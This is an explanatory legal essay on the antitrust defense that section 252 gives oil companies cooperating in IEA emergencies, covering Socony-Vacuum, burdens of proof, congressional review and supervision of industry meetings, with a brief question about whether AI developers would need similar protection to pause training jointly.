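# The antitrust defense for oil companies in IEA emergencies, and whether AI developers would need one to halt training together

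## Why oil companies needed legal protection to help in an emergency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) coordinates its 32 member countries' response to oil supply disruptions. Industrialized oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, after an embargo and a jump in prices for which they had no joint plan. The agency owns no wells, tankers or refineries, and it has always relied on oil companies for information, advice and practical help. In the United States, giving that help carries a legal risk, because competitors who meet to compare their supplies and decide who will ship what to whom can be accused of running a cartel. Since 1975, section 252 of the federal Energy Policy and Conservation Act has given the companies a limited defense against such accusations.

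### Antitrust law in brief

The core of American antitrust law is the *Sherman Act*, which Congress passed in 1890. Section 1 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act bans only unreasonable restraints, according to the guide to the antitrust laws from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. A literal reading would ban much ordinary business, since even two people who form a partnership stop competing with each other.

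Courts ordinarily use the rule of reason to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. A court looks at the business, its condition before and after the agreement, the problem the parties were trying to solve, their purpose, and the agreement's actual or probable effect. It then weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. This takes a lot of evidence, and the outcome is hard to predict.

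Under the per se rule, courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or limit output as illegal without examining their reasons or effects. A company accused of price fixing can deny making the agreement, but it cannot argue that the agreement was justified.

A violation of section 1 is a felony. The maximum fine is $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who can also go to prison for up to ten years. The fine can exceed those limits, up to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost. According to the FTC, prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. But even if every federal official approves of what a group of companies is doing, others can still take the companies to court. Private parties harmed by a violation can sue for three times their damages ("treble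 damages") and ask a court to stop the conduct. Under *15 USC 15c*, a state attorney general can sue in federal court for money on behalf of the state's residents, and most states also have their own antitrust laws.

The form of a legal protection therefore matters. An antitrust exemption, which press reports also call a waiver, takes conduct outside the antitrust laws. An antitrust defense leaves those laws in force, so a plaintiff can still sue, and the company must then plead the defense and prove that it met the conditions. The difference is somewhat smaller in practice, because a company that relies on an exemption may also have to show that its conduct qualifies. A promise not to prosecute is weaker than either. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge conduct that a company proposes, but the letter does not bind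 private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the department can change its mind.

Some official sources describe the oil companies' protection imprecisely. The FTC calls it a "limited antitrust exemption" in a summary of the 1975 statute, and the U.S. Code at one point uses the word "immunity". The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998), the document under which the companies cooperate, uses the accurate term, "defense".

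### Socony-Vacuum: approval that was not approval

A company can still need legal protection when the government has encouraged it to cooperate. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, the oil industry cited something close to such encouragement in its defense, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in May 1940.

There was a glut of oil after prospectors found the huge East Texas field in 1930, and at one point crude fell to 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Small independent refiners had little storage, and if they shut down they risked losing their crude supply and their regular customers. So they kept refining and sold the surplus for whatever they could get. The trade called this surplus "distress gasoline", and it lowered the price for everybody.

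The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 had given industries a legal way to deal with such problems together. The President could approve a code of fair competition for an industry, and any action that complied with the code was exempt from the antitrust laws. The petroleum industry got its code that August, and the Secretary of the Interior administered it. In 1934 he approved four programs under which the large companies bought distress gasoline from the independents. The programs were short-lived because the Justice Department questioned their legality.

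In early 1935 the large companies started another buying program without it. Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum who also chaired an industry committee under the code, organized the program. His committees worked out that about 17 independent refiners would produce 600 to 700 tank cars of distress gasoline a month. Each large company chose one or more refiners as its "dancing partner" and took responsibility for buying their surplus at the going market price. Nobody signed a contract. Every month the secretary of a refiners' association surveyed how much surplus each refiner would have, the committee reviewed the figures, and its members said how much they would buy and from whom. A smaller group found buyers for any surplus that turned up between meetings.

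In March 1935, the first month, the companies bought 757 tank cars. The low quotation for gasoline on the Oklahoma spot market rose from 4.375 cents a gallon on March 4 to 5.625 cents on June 3, while the average service-station price in 28 Midwestern cities rose from 12.56 to 13.56 cents. Other forces also raised prices, including growing demand and a new federal law against shipping illegally produced oil. The Court held that these other causes made no difference, as long as the buying had contributed to the rise.

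In July 1934 the Administrator wrote to Arnott asking him to help end retail price wars and "stabilize the price level". According to evidence the defendants offered, Arnott's lawyer advised him that the letter was not exactly an approval but was "for all practical purposes a complete protection". In March 1935 Arnott discussed the buying programs with the board that advised the Administrator. Its chairman asked him whether the programs violated the antitrust laws. Arnott said he did not believe so, and nobody told him to stop.

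The Administrator also warned on April 2, 1935 that agreements which might conflict with the antitrust laws needed specific approval if the companies wanted protection, and said he would be glad to consider any that were submitted. Arnott never asked for approval. He had told an industry meeting in March that earlier group agreements, which had to go through Washington, "disappeared in a sort of cloud of mystery". Yet the defendants offered to prove that in May the board's chairman asked him to do for Pennsylvania's refiners what he had done further west.

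Prosecutors obtained an indictment in December 1936. The jury convicted 16 companies and 30 individuals, but the trial judge threw out or reopened many of the verdicts, leaving 12 companies and five executives convicted. The judge fined each company $5,000 and each executive $1,000. An appeals court then ordered a new trial, ruling that the jury should have been allowed to decide whether the program was reasonable.

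The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an agreement formed to raise, lower or stabilize prices was illegal per se, and that neither the harm from distress gasoline nor the buyers' good intentions could justify one. This made most of the evidence about officials irrelevant. The companies had conceded that they lacked the approval required for immunity. They wanted to use what officials knew to show that their purpose was reasonable, which did not matter under the per se rule.

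The Court rejected the immunity argument anyway. Government employees might have known of the programs and "winked at them or tacitly approved them", but that did not protect the companies, because an industry could obtain immunity only in the precise way Congress had specified. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would decide national policy on competition instead of Congress and the people to whom it had delegated the decision. The companies lacked immunity even though the program pursued the same ends as the Recovery Act and officials could have approved much the same program if someone had applied.

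Even a proper approval would have protected the companies only until the Recovery Act lapsed in June 1935. The buying continued into 1936, and a continuing conspiracy is in effect renewed every day, so the companies would have been exposed to antitrust liability after the lapse.

The Court closed one loophole but left Congress able to lift the ban, and both points matter for the later oil emergencies. In a footnote, the Court listed cases in which Congress had already lifted it, for railroads, securities brokers and coal producers, and observed that the typical method was scrutiny and approval by designated public representatives.

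### The 1973-74 crisis and the International Energy Agency

That was still the law when the next major oil crisis came, this time a shortage. The embargo of 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, and the steep rise in world oil prices that came with it disrupted the economies of most importing countries. They had no effective joint response, and many looked for supplies on their own. In 1974 the United States called a conference in Washington that led to a treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, which the United States signed on November 18. The treaty created the IEA as an autonomous body within the OECD, an organization of industrialized countries, with a Governing Board of senior energy officials to make the main decisions and a secretariat to support them.

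The treaty's main emergency tool was oil allocation. In a serious disruption, members must share the available oil according to an agreed formula. This is drastic, since someone has to redirect cargoes from one country to another. Once the IEA has activated the system, the U.S. Code allows the President to order American companies to supply the oil, in amounts and at prices that he sets. As of 1998, the members had never triggered the system.

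Members developed a second tool after the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war, by which time they had built up strategic stocks. In July 1984, at American urging, the Governing Board adopted a decision on coordinated stock drawdown, in which several members release government-held or government-controlled oil at once. This puts more oil on the market, and buyers and sellers do most of the distributing. In 1995 the members committed to consider a coordinated drawdown first in a disruption, before allocation.

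Stock release is also the tool the IEA is using in 2026. On March 11 its members agreed to release 400 million barrels in response to the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the largest release in the agency's history. *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they had released about 330 million by mid-October, with about 100 million still to come. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that the Governing Board had by then decided to speed up the rest and put diesel first, because wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and disrupted tanker traffic.

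### What the companies do, and why it looks like collusion

Oil companies hold most of what governments need to carry out the IEA treaty. They know where the tankers are, which refinery can run which crude, and how much oil is in storage. The IEA has therefore used companies to develop its emergency measures and test them in exercises, and may also use them to advise on and carry out those measures in a real emergency. It set up standing groups for this purpose, such as an Industry Advisory Board and, for emergencies, an Industry Supply Advisory Group. In 1998 the American participants included Exxon, Mobil, Chevron, Texaco, Shell and Amoco, which were each other's main rivals.

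The Department of Energy lists what the companies may have to do, and much of it would worry an antitrust lawyer. For example, they may give the IEA and one another confidential data. Exchanging information is not price fixing in itself. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the Court distinguished two earlier cases in which makers of flooring and of cement had gathered and circulated business information without agreeing on prices, and a majority had found nothing unlawful on the facts. But a cartel needs good figures on its members' supplies, and Arnott's program began each month with a survey to collect such figures.

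In an allocation emergency, the companies may pool tankers, terminals, storage and pipelines "without regard to ownership" to avoid split cargoes, long hauls and idle time in port. A court applying the rule of reason might well accept this pooling as an efficiency. Deciding together whose oil goes to which country is harder to defend, because competitors who assign customers or territories among themselves are dividing a market.

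Changing production carries the most obvious antitrust risk. The permitted steps include raising or lowering oil output, adjusting what refineries make, and exchanging refinery capacity. An agreement among competitors to produce less is an output restriction even in an emergency.

Under the per se rule, good motives are not a defense, and a company that pleads that officials asked it to help is in roughly Arnott's position. A court might still have distinguished a treaty obligation from a cartel, since the IEA wants to spread a shortage fairly or relieve it, while the companies in 1935 wanted higher prices. Waiting for a real emergency would not have removed the risk, because an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if nobody acts on it. Companies also risked breach of contract, since diverting a cargo to a needier country would break a promise to the original buyer. According to the Department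 of Energy, everyone recognized these risks from the outset, and Congress enacted section 252 in 1975 to make it easier for American companies to take part.

Competing AI developers would face a similar problem if they agreed to stop training more capable models for a time or until some condition is met. On its face, such a training halt would also be an agreement between rivals to limit output, and encouragement from officials would not by itself make it lawful. The question is whether the developers would need legal protection comparable to the oil companies', and what it would have to contain.

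## The 1975 statute: what the defense covers and who must prove what

American oil companies had worked together under legal protection before the IEA existed, during the Suez crisis of 1956. That protection came from section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. Section 708 let the President approve voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, and it protected the companies that took part from the antitrust laws.

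In a 1967 letter to an Interior Department official, *Letter From the Manager of the Government Relations Department*, Luke Finlay of Standard Oil of New Jersey explained how this had worked. A plan of action under section 708 was in place by August 10, 1956, about two weeks after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal. It created a Middle East Emergency Committee of American companies and allowed it to deal with foreign agencies and foreign industry groups. The committee worked with three European committees in turn, the last of which took over after the canal and the pipelines from Iraq had closed. Each time, a federal administrator approved the American committee's activities, which brought them under section 708's protection.

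Attorney General Herbert Brownell reluctantly approved an amended version of the scheme on December 3. The plan was for 15 American companies to pool their resources to supply Britain, France and other allies, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss* (1956). Brownell said it had features he "might well deem objectionable in other circumstances", but that the free world had too few tankers to supply Western Europe without it.

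When war in the Middle East threatened supplies again in 1967, there was pressure in Europe for an oil industry group that would work directly with the OECD. Finlay wrote that his company's lawyers thought Americans could take part without a new law only through a committee under section 708.

### Two laws in one week

The IEA also relied on section 708 at first. In 1975 the President asked a number of American companies to enter into a voluntary agreement under that section, and the government published the agreement on April 8. But section 708 left most of the safeguards to the Attorney General and whichever agency sponsored an agreement, and some in Congress wanted the safeguards written into the statute. In July the Senate Banking Committee complained that the existing provisions were open-ended.

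Congress then passed two solutions. The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975*, which President Ford signed on December 16, rewrote section 708 and added a section 708A specifically for agreements that served the IEA. On December 22 he signed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which contains section 252. Congress had foreseen the overlap and had provided that section 708A would give way to the energy bill if that bill passed.

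As a result, section 708A never governed an IEA agreement. It was due to take effect on April 14, 1976, 120 days after Ford signed it. Section 252 (*International voluntary agreements* in the U.S. Code) became the only route for such agreements on March 21, 90 days after its enactment. According to the Department of Energy, the 1975 agreement ended that day. The government published its replacement on April 1. Companies that joined the new agreement within 45 days kept their existing approvals for membership in IEA groups.

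Section 708A also closed the route the companies had used in the Suez crisis. With the energy law in force, neither section 708 nor section 708A could cover a petroleum agreement that carried out a program of international cooperation. The Federal Energy Administration warned at the time that the two bills together would prevent voluntary agreements on international oil supply outside the IEA's program, and that this might make it harder to respond flexibly to a disruption. Its letter is in the White House file on the bill, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *12/16/75 S1537 Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* (1975).

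The file also shows that the companies' protection could easily lapse. The Defense Production Act expired on November 30, 1975, before Congress had finished renewing it. The Federal Energy Administration wrote that there must be "no doubt" about the immunity of companies working with the IEA, and Congress had to pass a separate bill to cover the gap.

### What the company must prove

Subsection (f) provides the defense to companies that produce, transport, refine, distribute or store petroleum products. They can raise it in any civil or criminal case under the antitrust laws "or any similar State law". The *Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (1975) defined the antitrust laws to include the Sherman Act, the other main federal competition statutes and the FTC's own statute. Without the words about state law, a state attorney general could use a state antitrust act to challenge conduct that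 the federal government had approved. Subsection (f) provides no defense under foreign competition law, which may also apply when companies move oil between IEA countries.

The company has the burden of proof on almost everything. It must prove that:

- it took the challenged action while developing a voluntary agreement or plan of action under section 252, or to carry out one that had the required approval;
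- if it was carrying out an agreement or plan, the action was specified in it or was within its "reasonable contemplation";
- it complied with section 252 and with the rules that agencies have issued under it.

Arnott's gasoline-buying program of 1935 would have failed at the outset, because nobody had approved it.

Companies need the defense while they are developing a plan because rivals have to meet and discuss who could ship what. No approved plan exists at that stage, so subsection (f) exempts them from showing that an action was in one. They still have to follow the rules for meetings and records.

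Once there is a plan, the phrase "reasonable contemplation" gives companies some room to take steps the plan doesn't list, since nobody can list every step before an emergency. If a plan provides for sharing tankers and pipelines, and a damaged port forces the companies to share barges as well, a court would probably accept the barge sharing. It would be much less likely to accept an agreement on retail prices. Section 252 does not define "reasonable contemplation", so a company that goes beyond the listed steps takes a risk.

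Congress limited this risk by requiring detail. Under subsection (d), the Attorney General may not approve a plan of action unless it describes the types of action companies may take, as specifically as is reasonable given what is known at the time. Companies can see more clearly what a detailed plan allows, but such a plan may fit the actual emergency less well.

The compliance requirement may be the easiest to fail, since the rules on meetings, records and confidential data are extensive. A company might lose its defense over a missing record, even for an action that officials had approved. A court could be lenient about a trivial slip. The wording of section 252 gives some support for this, because Congress required companies only to have "complied", whereas in section 708A it required them to have "fully complied".

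The voluntary agreement gives companies two further assurances. If an official fails to do something the agreement requires, the defense remains available to companies that acted in accordance with the agreement. And if the Secretary of Energy or the Attorney General decides that a company's action does not carry out an approved plan, the company can still raise the defense for what it did before receiving notice. It must still meet the conditions in subsection (f). The Attorney General approved the agreement under the statute, so the agreement cannot protect anything that Congress left unprotected.

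### What the opponent must prove

An action that meets all these conditions is still unprotected if the company took it "for the purpose of injuring competition". The plaintiff or prosecutor, rather than the company, has the burden of proof on that purpose.

Section 708A, by contrast, limited the defense to things a company had done "in good faith". Since good faith was part of the defense, the company would presumably have had to prove it. Several agencies objected to this test in letters held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, though none thought it was worth a veto. The Justice Department thought it would add an "unnecessary degree of evidentiary difficulty" to any lawsuit. The State Department called it subjective. The General Services Administration, which was responsible for some of the government's emergency planning, warned that such language could discourage companies from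 volunteering.

Section 252 has no good-faith test. Its wording is closer to a draft of section 708A that the Senate Banking Committee published in July 1975, which used language from the Senate's version of the energy bill. Under that draft, a company lost the defense if the plaintiff proved that it had acted "unnecessarily and for the purpose of injuring competition". The final text of section 252 omits "unnecessarily", so a plaintiff who proves that purpose does not also have to prove that the action was unnecessary.

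The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose three companies agree to cut output at one refinery and run another harder, and the only evidence is that they did so and that the plan allowed it. Under a good-faith test, the companies would need witnesses or documents to explain their motives. Under section 252, they would win on this point because their opponent would have to prove an improper motive and has no evidence of one.

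Purpose is also separate from effect. Companies that divide up scarce oil or change refinery output together are competing less, whatever their reasons. If that were enough to defeat the defense, it wouldn't protect the conduct it was meant to cover. Section 252 reverses the role of motive in *Socony-Vacuum*, where the defendants' motives could not save them. An approved agreement can be lawful under section 252 even if it would otherwise be illegal per se, but the companies' motives can make them liable.

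The hard cases would involve mixed motives. A company may reroute a tanker both because a needier country is short of oil and because the change will hurt a rival. Section 252 does not specify whether injuring competition must be the only purpose, the main one, or just one among several. One argument for requiring it to be at least a main purpose is that almost any business decision in a shortage has some advantage for the company that makes it. The argument against is that Congress used the word "predominantly" in the part of section 252 that deals with broken contracts, but not here.

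A dispute about purpose can also be slow and expensive. It depends on emails and testimony, so a court may be unable to settle it at the start of a case.

### Approval and emergencies

Companies cannot carry out an agreement or plan until the Attorney General has consulted the FTC and approved it. They must submit it in writing 20 days before it takes effect, although during an emergency the Secretary of Energy can shorten this period if the Attorney General approves. The FTC must publish its views.

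Under the voluntary agreement, a plan counts as approved during an emergency if neither the Secretary nor the Attorney General objects within 20 days, so that tankers don't have to wait while officials review documents. But section 252 requires the Attorney General's approval, and a plaintiff could argue that silence does not satisfy it. The companies could answer that the Attorney General approved the whole agreement, including its rule about silence, but it would be safer to get a signed approval.

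The Attorney General can also amend or revoke an agreement or plan at any time, and any interested person can request this. Revocation removes protection only for what the companies do afterwards. If it also removed protection for past conduct, few companies would want to rely on an approval, since a new Attorney General could expose them to treble damages for years of earlier actions.

Subsection (l) adds that the antitrust defense covers the international allocation of petroleum only if the IEA treaty requires it during an "international energy supply emergency". Subsection (k) defines such an emergency as a period that begins when the President determines that chapters III and IV of the treaty require allocation. The period can last at most 90 days. The President can declare further periods of up to 90 days, but must make and publish a new determination each time.

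The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Available to the President* (1982) explains that, under the treaty, the IEA's emergency system can start only if at least one member country, or the group as a whole, loses 7 percent or more of its oil supplies. The department expected courts to defer heavily to a President's judgment about what the treaty obliged the United States to do. But the treaty must impose some obligation in the first place, so the President cannot simply declare that oil is short.

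Under the defense, companies can design and test an oil allocation system in ordinary times, but they cannot use the system to move actual oil until both the treaty and the President's determination call for it. When the emergency ends, the voluntary agreement forbids them to start anything new and normally gives them up to 90 days to finish what they have begun. As of 1998, companies had never needed the defense for a real allocation.

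Congress also limited the defense to the treaty's original purposes. In 1975 it defined the International Energy Program as the original treaty plus technical corrections and changes that admitted new members. The Department of Justice concluded in 1982 that the Act could not cover any later substantive change. Congress did not extend section 252 to the IEA's 1984 decision on coordinated stock drawdown until 1998.

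According to the Department of Justice, the legislative history shows that Congress also did not intend the defense to cover agreements among oil companies about allocation or prices inside the United States, even to ease shortages caused by sending oil abroad. If one company sends a cargo abroad and loses sales at home while its competitors keep theirs, the companies therefore cannot rely on section 252 to share that loss. The department thought the President might be able to order a limited "fair sharing" program instead, under his separate power to compel international allocation. It reasoned that companies might refuse to cooperate voluntarily without some assurance that they would not lose out to their rivals.

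### What Congress kept for itself

Congress wanted to help companies work with the IEA without endorsing the treaty's specific terms, so the 1975 Act provides that it does not amount to congressional approval of them. Congress also kept the right to send committee representatives to meetings and to see the transcripts.

For the first decade, Congress used expiry dates to keep control of the defense. It extended section 252 ten times between June 1979 and March 1984, sometimes for only a month and sometimes after the authority had already expired. According to the U.S. Code, the authority ran until July 1, 1982, and Congress passed the next extension on July 19. The authority expired again at the end of 1983 and was not extended until March 20, 1984. Unless these extensions were retroactive, the companies had no protection for anything they did in the gaps. A company planning for emergencies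 years ahead would have had little assurance that the defense would be in force when it was needed.

Congress removed section 252's expiry clause in July 1985, so the authority is now permanent unless Congress repeals it. The same 1985 law gave Congress a chance to block the defense for "Type 1 activities". Section 252 takes its definition of these activities from the IEA's Emergency Management Manual of December 1982, so the scope of this American legal defense depends partly on an international agency's manual. Because the section cites a dated edition, a later revision of the manual would not change the activities for which Congress can block the defense.

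The Secretary of Energy must send Congress any plan of action that the Attorney General approved after July 2, 1985. Congress then has 90 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. If it does, companies have neither the antitrust defense nor the contract defense for Type 1 activities under that plan. Otherwise, both defenses become available when the 90 days end, or sooner if either the House or the Senate rejects a resolution. A Senate committee cannot block a resolution by failing to act on it, because after 20 days any senator can move to take it out of committee. Senate debate on the resolution itself is limited to 10 hours.

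A stronger congressional veto would have raised a constitutional problem. In its 1982 memorandum, the Department of Justice objected to other parts of the energy law that let one or both houses control executive action by vote, without sending anything to the President. The Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional the following year, in *INS v. Chadha*. A joint resolution avoids the problem because it goes to the President for signature, but this also makes it much harder to use. The plan will have come from the President's own Energy Secretary, so the President would probably veto a resolution against it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

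The waiting period is probably a more serious constraint. The 90 days exclude adjournments of more than three days, so the wait can be considerably longer. Section 252 allows officials to shorten the 20-day review by the Attorney General and the FTC in an emergency, but has no such exception for the wait in Congress. If companies wrote a new plan after an emergency had begun, they might have no defense for its Type 1 activities until the President's first 90-day period had ended, so a plan of this kind has to exist beforehand. The government added a Second Plan of Action in 1988, which describes what companies may do when the IEA allocates oil.

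### Broken contracts

Subsection (j) provides a separate defense for a company that breaks a contract by diverting a cargo. The company can raise this defense in federal or state court if the breach was "caused predominantly" by action the company took during an international energy supply emergency to carry out an approved agreement or plan.

Section 708A would have required that the action "solely" caused the breach. Suppose a company sends a tanker to Rotterdam under an approved plan and arranges a replacement for the original customer, but a short dock strike delays the replacement. The rerouting is the main reason the customer goes without oil, but not the only one. The company could use the defense in section 252, but it could not have used the one in section 708A.

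The contract defense is in one respect easier to establish than the antitrust defense. Subsection (j) does not require the company to prove that it followed every rule on meetings and records, and it has no exception for conduct meant to injure competition. Subsection (f)'s special rules on the burden of proof do not apply either, so under the ordinary approach the company, as the party raising the defense, would have to prove what caused the breach.

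The contract defense in subsection (j) is narrower in another respect, because it covers only action during an international energy supply emergency, which is still defined only in terms of allocation. Congress did not change this definition when it extended the antitrust defense to stock drawdown in 1998. So a company that helps with a coordinated stock release may have a defense against an antitrust suit, but it has no defense under subsection (j) if it breaks a contract while doing so, unless the President has also determined that the treaty requires allocation. Otherwise, it would have to rely on ordinary contract law or on a clause in the contract that excuses it in an emergency.

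### Three companies and a price

The whole test can be applied to an imaginary case in which the President has declared an emergency and companies A, B and C belong to the voluntary agreement. An approved plan allows them to use each other's tankers to avoid long voyages. At a properly recorded meeting, with a federal official present, they agree to send A's tanker to Rotterdam instead of Houston and to supply A's customer in Houston from one of B's ships. C gives up a berth in port to make this possible. As the meeting ends, C's manager tells the others what C will charge for diesel next month and suggests that they would be wise to match it. A and B do not reply. The next month all three charge the same price, and a trucking company sues them for treble damages.

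The oil companies have a strong defense for the rerouting because it was part of an approved plan, it took place in a declared emergency, and they followed the rules. The trucking company could overcome the defense only by proving that the oil companies meant to injure competition, for example with an email about driving a small importer out of business.

The defense does not cover the conversation about diesel. The plan did not provide for such a conversation, and it is hard to see how anyone could have reasonably contemplated one. When the Justice Department approved changes to the voluntary agreement in 1998, it described its role as making sure that the companies could not use the agreement "to collude on prices". Even without the defense, the trucking company still has to prove that the companies agreed on a price. C's suggestion and the matching prices are evidence of an agreement,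 but A and B can argue that they ignored the suggestion and followed the market. If the jury finds that they agreed, the agreement is ordinary price fixing, and the emergency does not excuse it.

It is harder to decide whether C's remark endangers the defense for the rerouting. Section 252 protects particular actions, so one unprotected conversation should not cancel the protection for everything else. But the trucking company could use the remark as evidence of purpose, arguing that the companies moved the tanker to make diesel scarcer in Houston and raise the price. B's replacement cargo would be a good answer, because companies that wanted a shortage in Houston would hardly have replaced the cargo.

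If the companies had instead settled the rerouting in a private call, with no official present and no record, they would have broken the rules and could lose the defense for the rerouting even if nobody had mentioned prices. If only C had broken a rule, A and B would probably keep their protection, because subsection (f) is most naturally read as making each company answer for its own compliance. But it refers to "such persons", and a plaintiff could try to argue that one company's failure affects the whole group.

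A and B would also have been in a stronger position if they had objected to C's remark and asked the official to record it. Even under section 252, silence at a meeting of competitors can look like consent.

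## How the Justice Department and the FTC supervise the oil companies

The Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program sets the terms for day-to-day supervision of the oil companies. A number of companies agreed to it in 1976. The Attorney General added a Second Plan of Action in 1988 and extended the agreement to coordinated stock drawdown in 1998, after Congress had widened the defense. The Department of Energy's rules, 10 CFR part 209, add detail on meetings and records. The Department of Justice's *International Energy Program*, 28 CFR part 56, repeats the provisions on records almost word for word.

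### How a company joins

An American refiner that wants a seat on the Industry Advisory Board, through which oil companies advise the IEA about emergencies, must first become a participant in the agreement. The Secretary of Energy decides whether the company's participation would serve the agreement's purposes and sends its name to the Attorney General, who consults the FTC. If the Attorney General approves, the Secretary can invite the company in writing, and the company joins by accepting in writing. A refiner can also ask for an invitation, but it goes through the same review. The government publishes invitations and acceptances in the Federal Register, its official journal, so competitors and customers can find out who belongs.

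The approval can also cover the refiner's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies, if the ownership link is more than 50 percent. The refiner has to name each affiliate and explain why it should be included, and either the Secretary or the Attorney General can refuse. Without this provision, the defense might cover the office that planned a shipment but not the subsidiary that owned the tanker.

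In 1998 the Department of Energy listed 11 participants: Amoco, Ashland, ARCO, Caltex, Chevron, Conoco, Exxon, Mobil, Phillips, Shell and Texaco. Several have since merged with one another. In its meeting notices of November 2025 and June 2026, the department refers to "U.S. company members" of the Industry Advisory Board without naming them.

After joining the agreement, the refiner still needs an invitation from the IEA and approval from both the Secretary and the Attorney General to sit on the board. The Secretary informs the FTC. The refiner can then join a subgroup of the board by giving the officials ten days' written notice. Either the Secretary or the Attorney General can later end its membership. The antitrust agencies therefore know at any time which competitors sit on which committee.

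The refiner's obligations are fairly light. It promises to "endeavor in good faith" to help develop and carry out plans, but it can consider economic harm to itself. It can leave on 30 days' notice once it has met its existing obligations, although in an emergency the Secretary can postpone its departure by up to 60 days. The Secretary can also make a company leave on ten days' notice.

The agreement takes effect whenever section 252 or another statute authorizes it, so nobody has to sign it again when Congress renews the authority after a lapse. Lapses remained possible even after Congress removed section 252's own expiry clause in 1985, because the wider legal authority for taking part in the IEA still had an expiry date. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that this date had been June 1988 and was by then September 1994 (GAO 1993).

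### Who has to be in the room

The rules for a meeting depend on who holds it. If the companies hold their own meeting to draft a plan, a full-time federal employee must call and chair it. The Department of Energy must notify the Attorney General, the FTC and Congress, and normally has to publish a notice at least seven days ahead. Consumers, smaller oil companies and anyone else with an interest can attend and present their views, unless the President finds that an open meeting would harm American foreign policy.

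These rules are looser for meetings of IEA bodies, such as the Industry Advisory Board. An IEA body can meet in private, and no American official has to call or chair the meeting. Stricter rules would be hard to apply, because the IEA answers to all its member governments, and they would be unlikely to let one member's officials run its committees or to discuss their emergency stocks in public. An American company still may not take part unless a full-time federal employee is present.

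Companies must also give the Department of Energy 14 days' notice of a meeting, including the time, place, agenda and expected participants. The department can accept shorter notice if something unexpected comes up. If the participants plan to split into subgroups, they have to state how many will meet at the same time, so that the department can send enough people to watch them all.

The Departments of Energy, Justice and State and the FTC can each send someone to watch the oil companies, but the statute requires only one federal employee, who can come from any agency and need not be an antitrust lawyer. This is a weakness, because an energy specialist may not recognize a remark about prices that would alarm someone from the Antitrust Division.

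The Department of Energy normally keeps a verbatim transcript of each meeting. It can keep a less detailed record if a transcript is impracticable or if the main participants represent foreign governments, as they do at many IEA meetings. Someone outside the government may write that record, but the federal employee at the meeting must review it and fill any gaps. The U.S. Code gives congressional committees the right to see a transcript within 14 days.

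Members of the public can also request the records, and the government has fewer grounds than usual for refusing. It can withhold classified information, trade secrets and anything that another statute protects, but cannot use the other exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for internal deliberations. Classification can still keep a lot from the public. President Ford issued an executive order in August 1976 on classifying information obtained from the IEA's advisory bodies, and by 1979 the secrecy of the monitoring data had drawn complaints.

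### Recent meetings

The Industry Advisory Board still meets under these rules. In *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2026), the Department of Energy announced that the board would meet at IEA headquarters in Paris and online on June 17 and 18, alongside two committees of member governments, one for emergencies and one for the oil market. The companies planned to meet among themselves on June 10 to go over the emergency committee's agenda.

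Much of the June agenda concerned the current crisis. The governments planned to discuss the IEA's collective action, a disruption in supplies of liquefied petroleum gas, and how long it would take to rebuild infrastructure after the war in the Middle East. One item was "US Industry Response to Crisis". Attendance was open to the companies' lawyers and to officials from the Departments of Energy, Justice and State, the FTC, GAO, congressional committees and the European Commission, but not to the public.

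The Department of Energy has often published its meeting notices late. Its rules require at least seven days' notice, although it can shorten the period in unanticipated circumstances. It scheduled the notice for a March 26, 2025 meeting to be published that same day, citing "unavoidable logistical issues" (Department of Energy, 2025). It published the next notice on June 20 for meetings that began on June 25. Its notice for a November 19 meeting appeared on November 13, the day of the companies' preparatory meeting. The notice for March 25, 2026 came out two days ahead, according to PolicyRisk's *IEA Gears Up for Paris Meetings on Global Energy Crises* (2026). The notice for June 2026 was the only one of the five to meet the seven-day standard for the main meeting.

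A late notice probably does not endanger the companies' defense. The department is responsible for publishing it, and under the agreement a company does not lose its protection because an official fails to act. Since the public can't attend these meetings, the main harm is that outsiders learn about them too late to ask questions or object beforehand.

### Confidential data and private conversations

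Outside an emergency, the refiner can share confidential data only if the Secretary of Energy has approved that type of data in writing. The Secretary must first consult the State Department and get the agreement of the Attorney General, who must consult the FTC before agreeing. The Energy Department or the IEA then combines the companies' figures so that, as far as possible, nobody can identify any one company's data. For example, the refiner might learn how much diesel all the participants together hold in Rotterdam, but not how much its main rival holds.

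Combined figures are not always enough, because directing a particular cargo requires knowing who owns it and where it is. The Secretary can therefore release individual figures, again with the Attorney General's agreement, if they are necessary for developing, testing or carrying out the IEA's emergency measures. Data can also reach the IEA through the Departments of Energy and State, under separate safeguards in the U.S. Code's *Exchange of information with International Energy Agency*.

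The people who handle the data pose a further risk. In an allocation emergency or a test, the IEA convenes an Industry Supply Advisory Group, whose members come from the oil companies and may see confidential information about their employers' rivals. They are not allowed to pass it on to their employers unless the allocation work requires it. This rule is hard to enforce because they still remember the information when they return to their old jobs.

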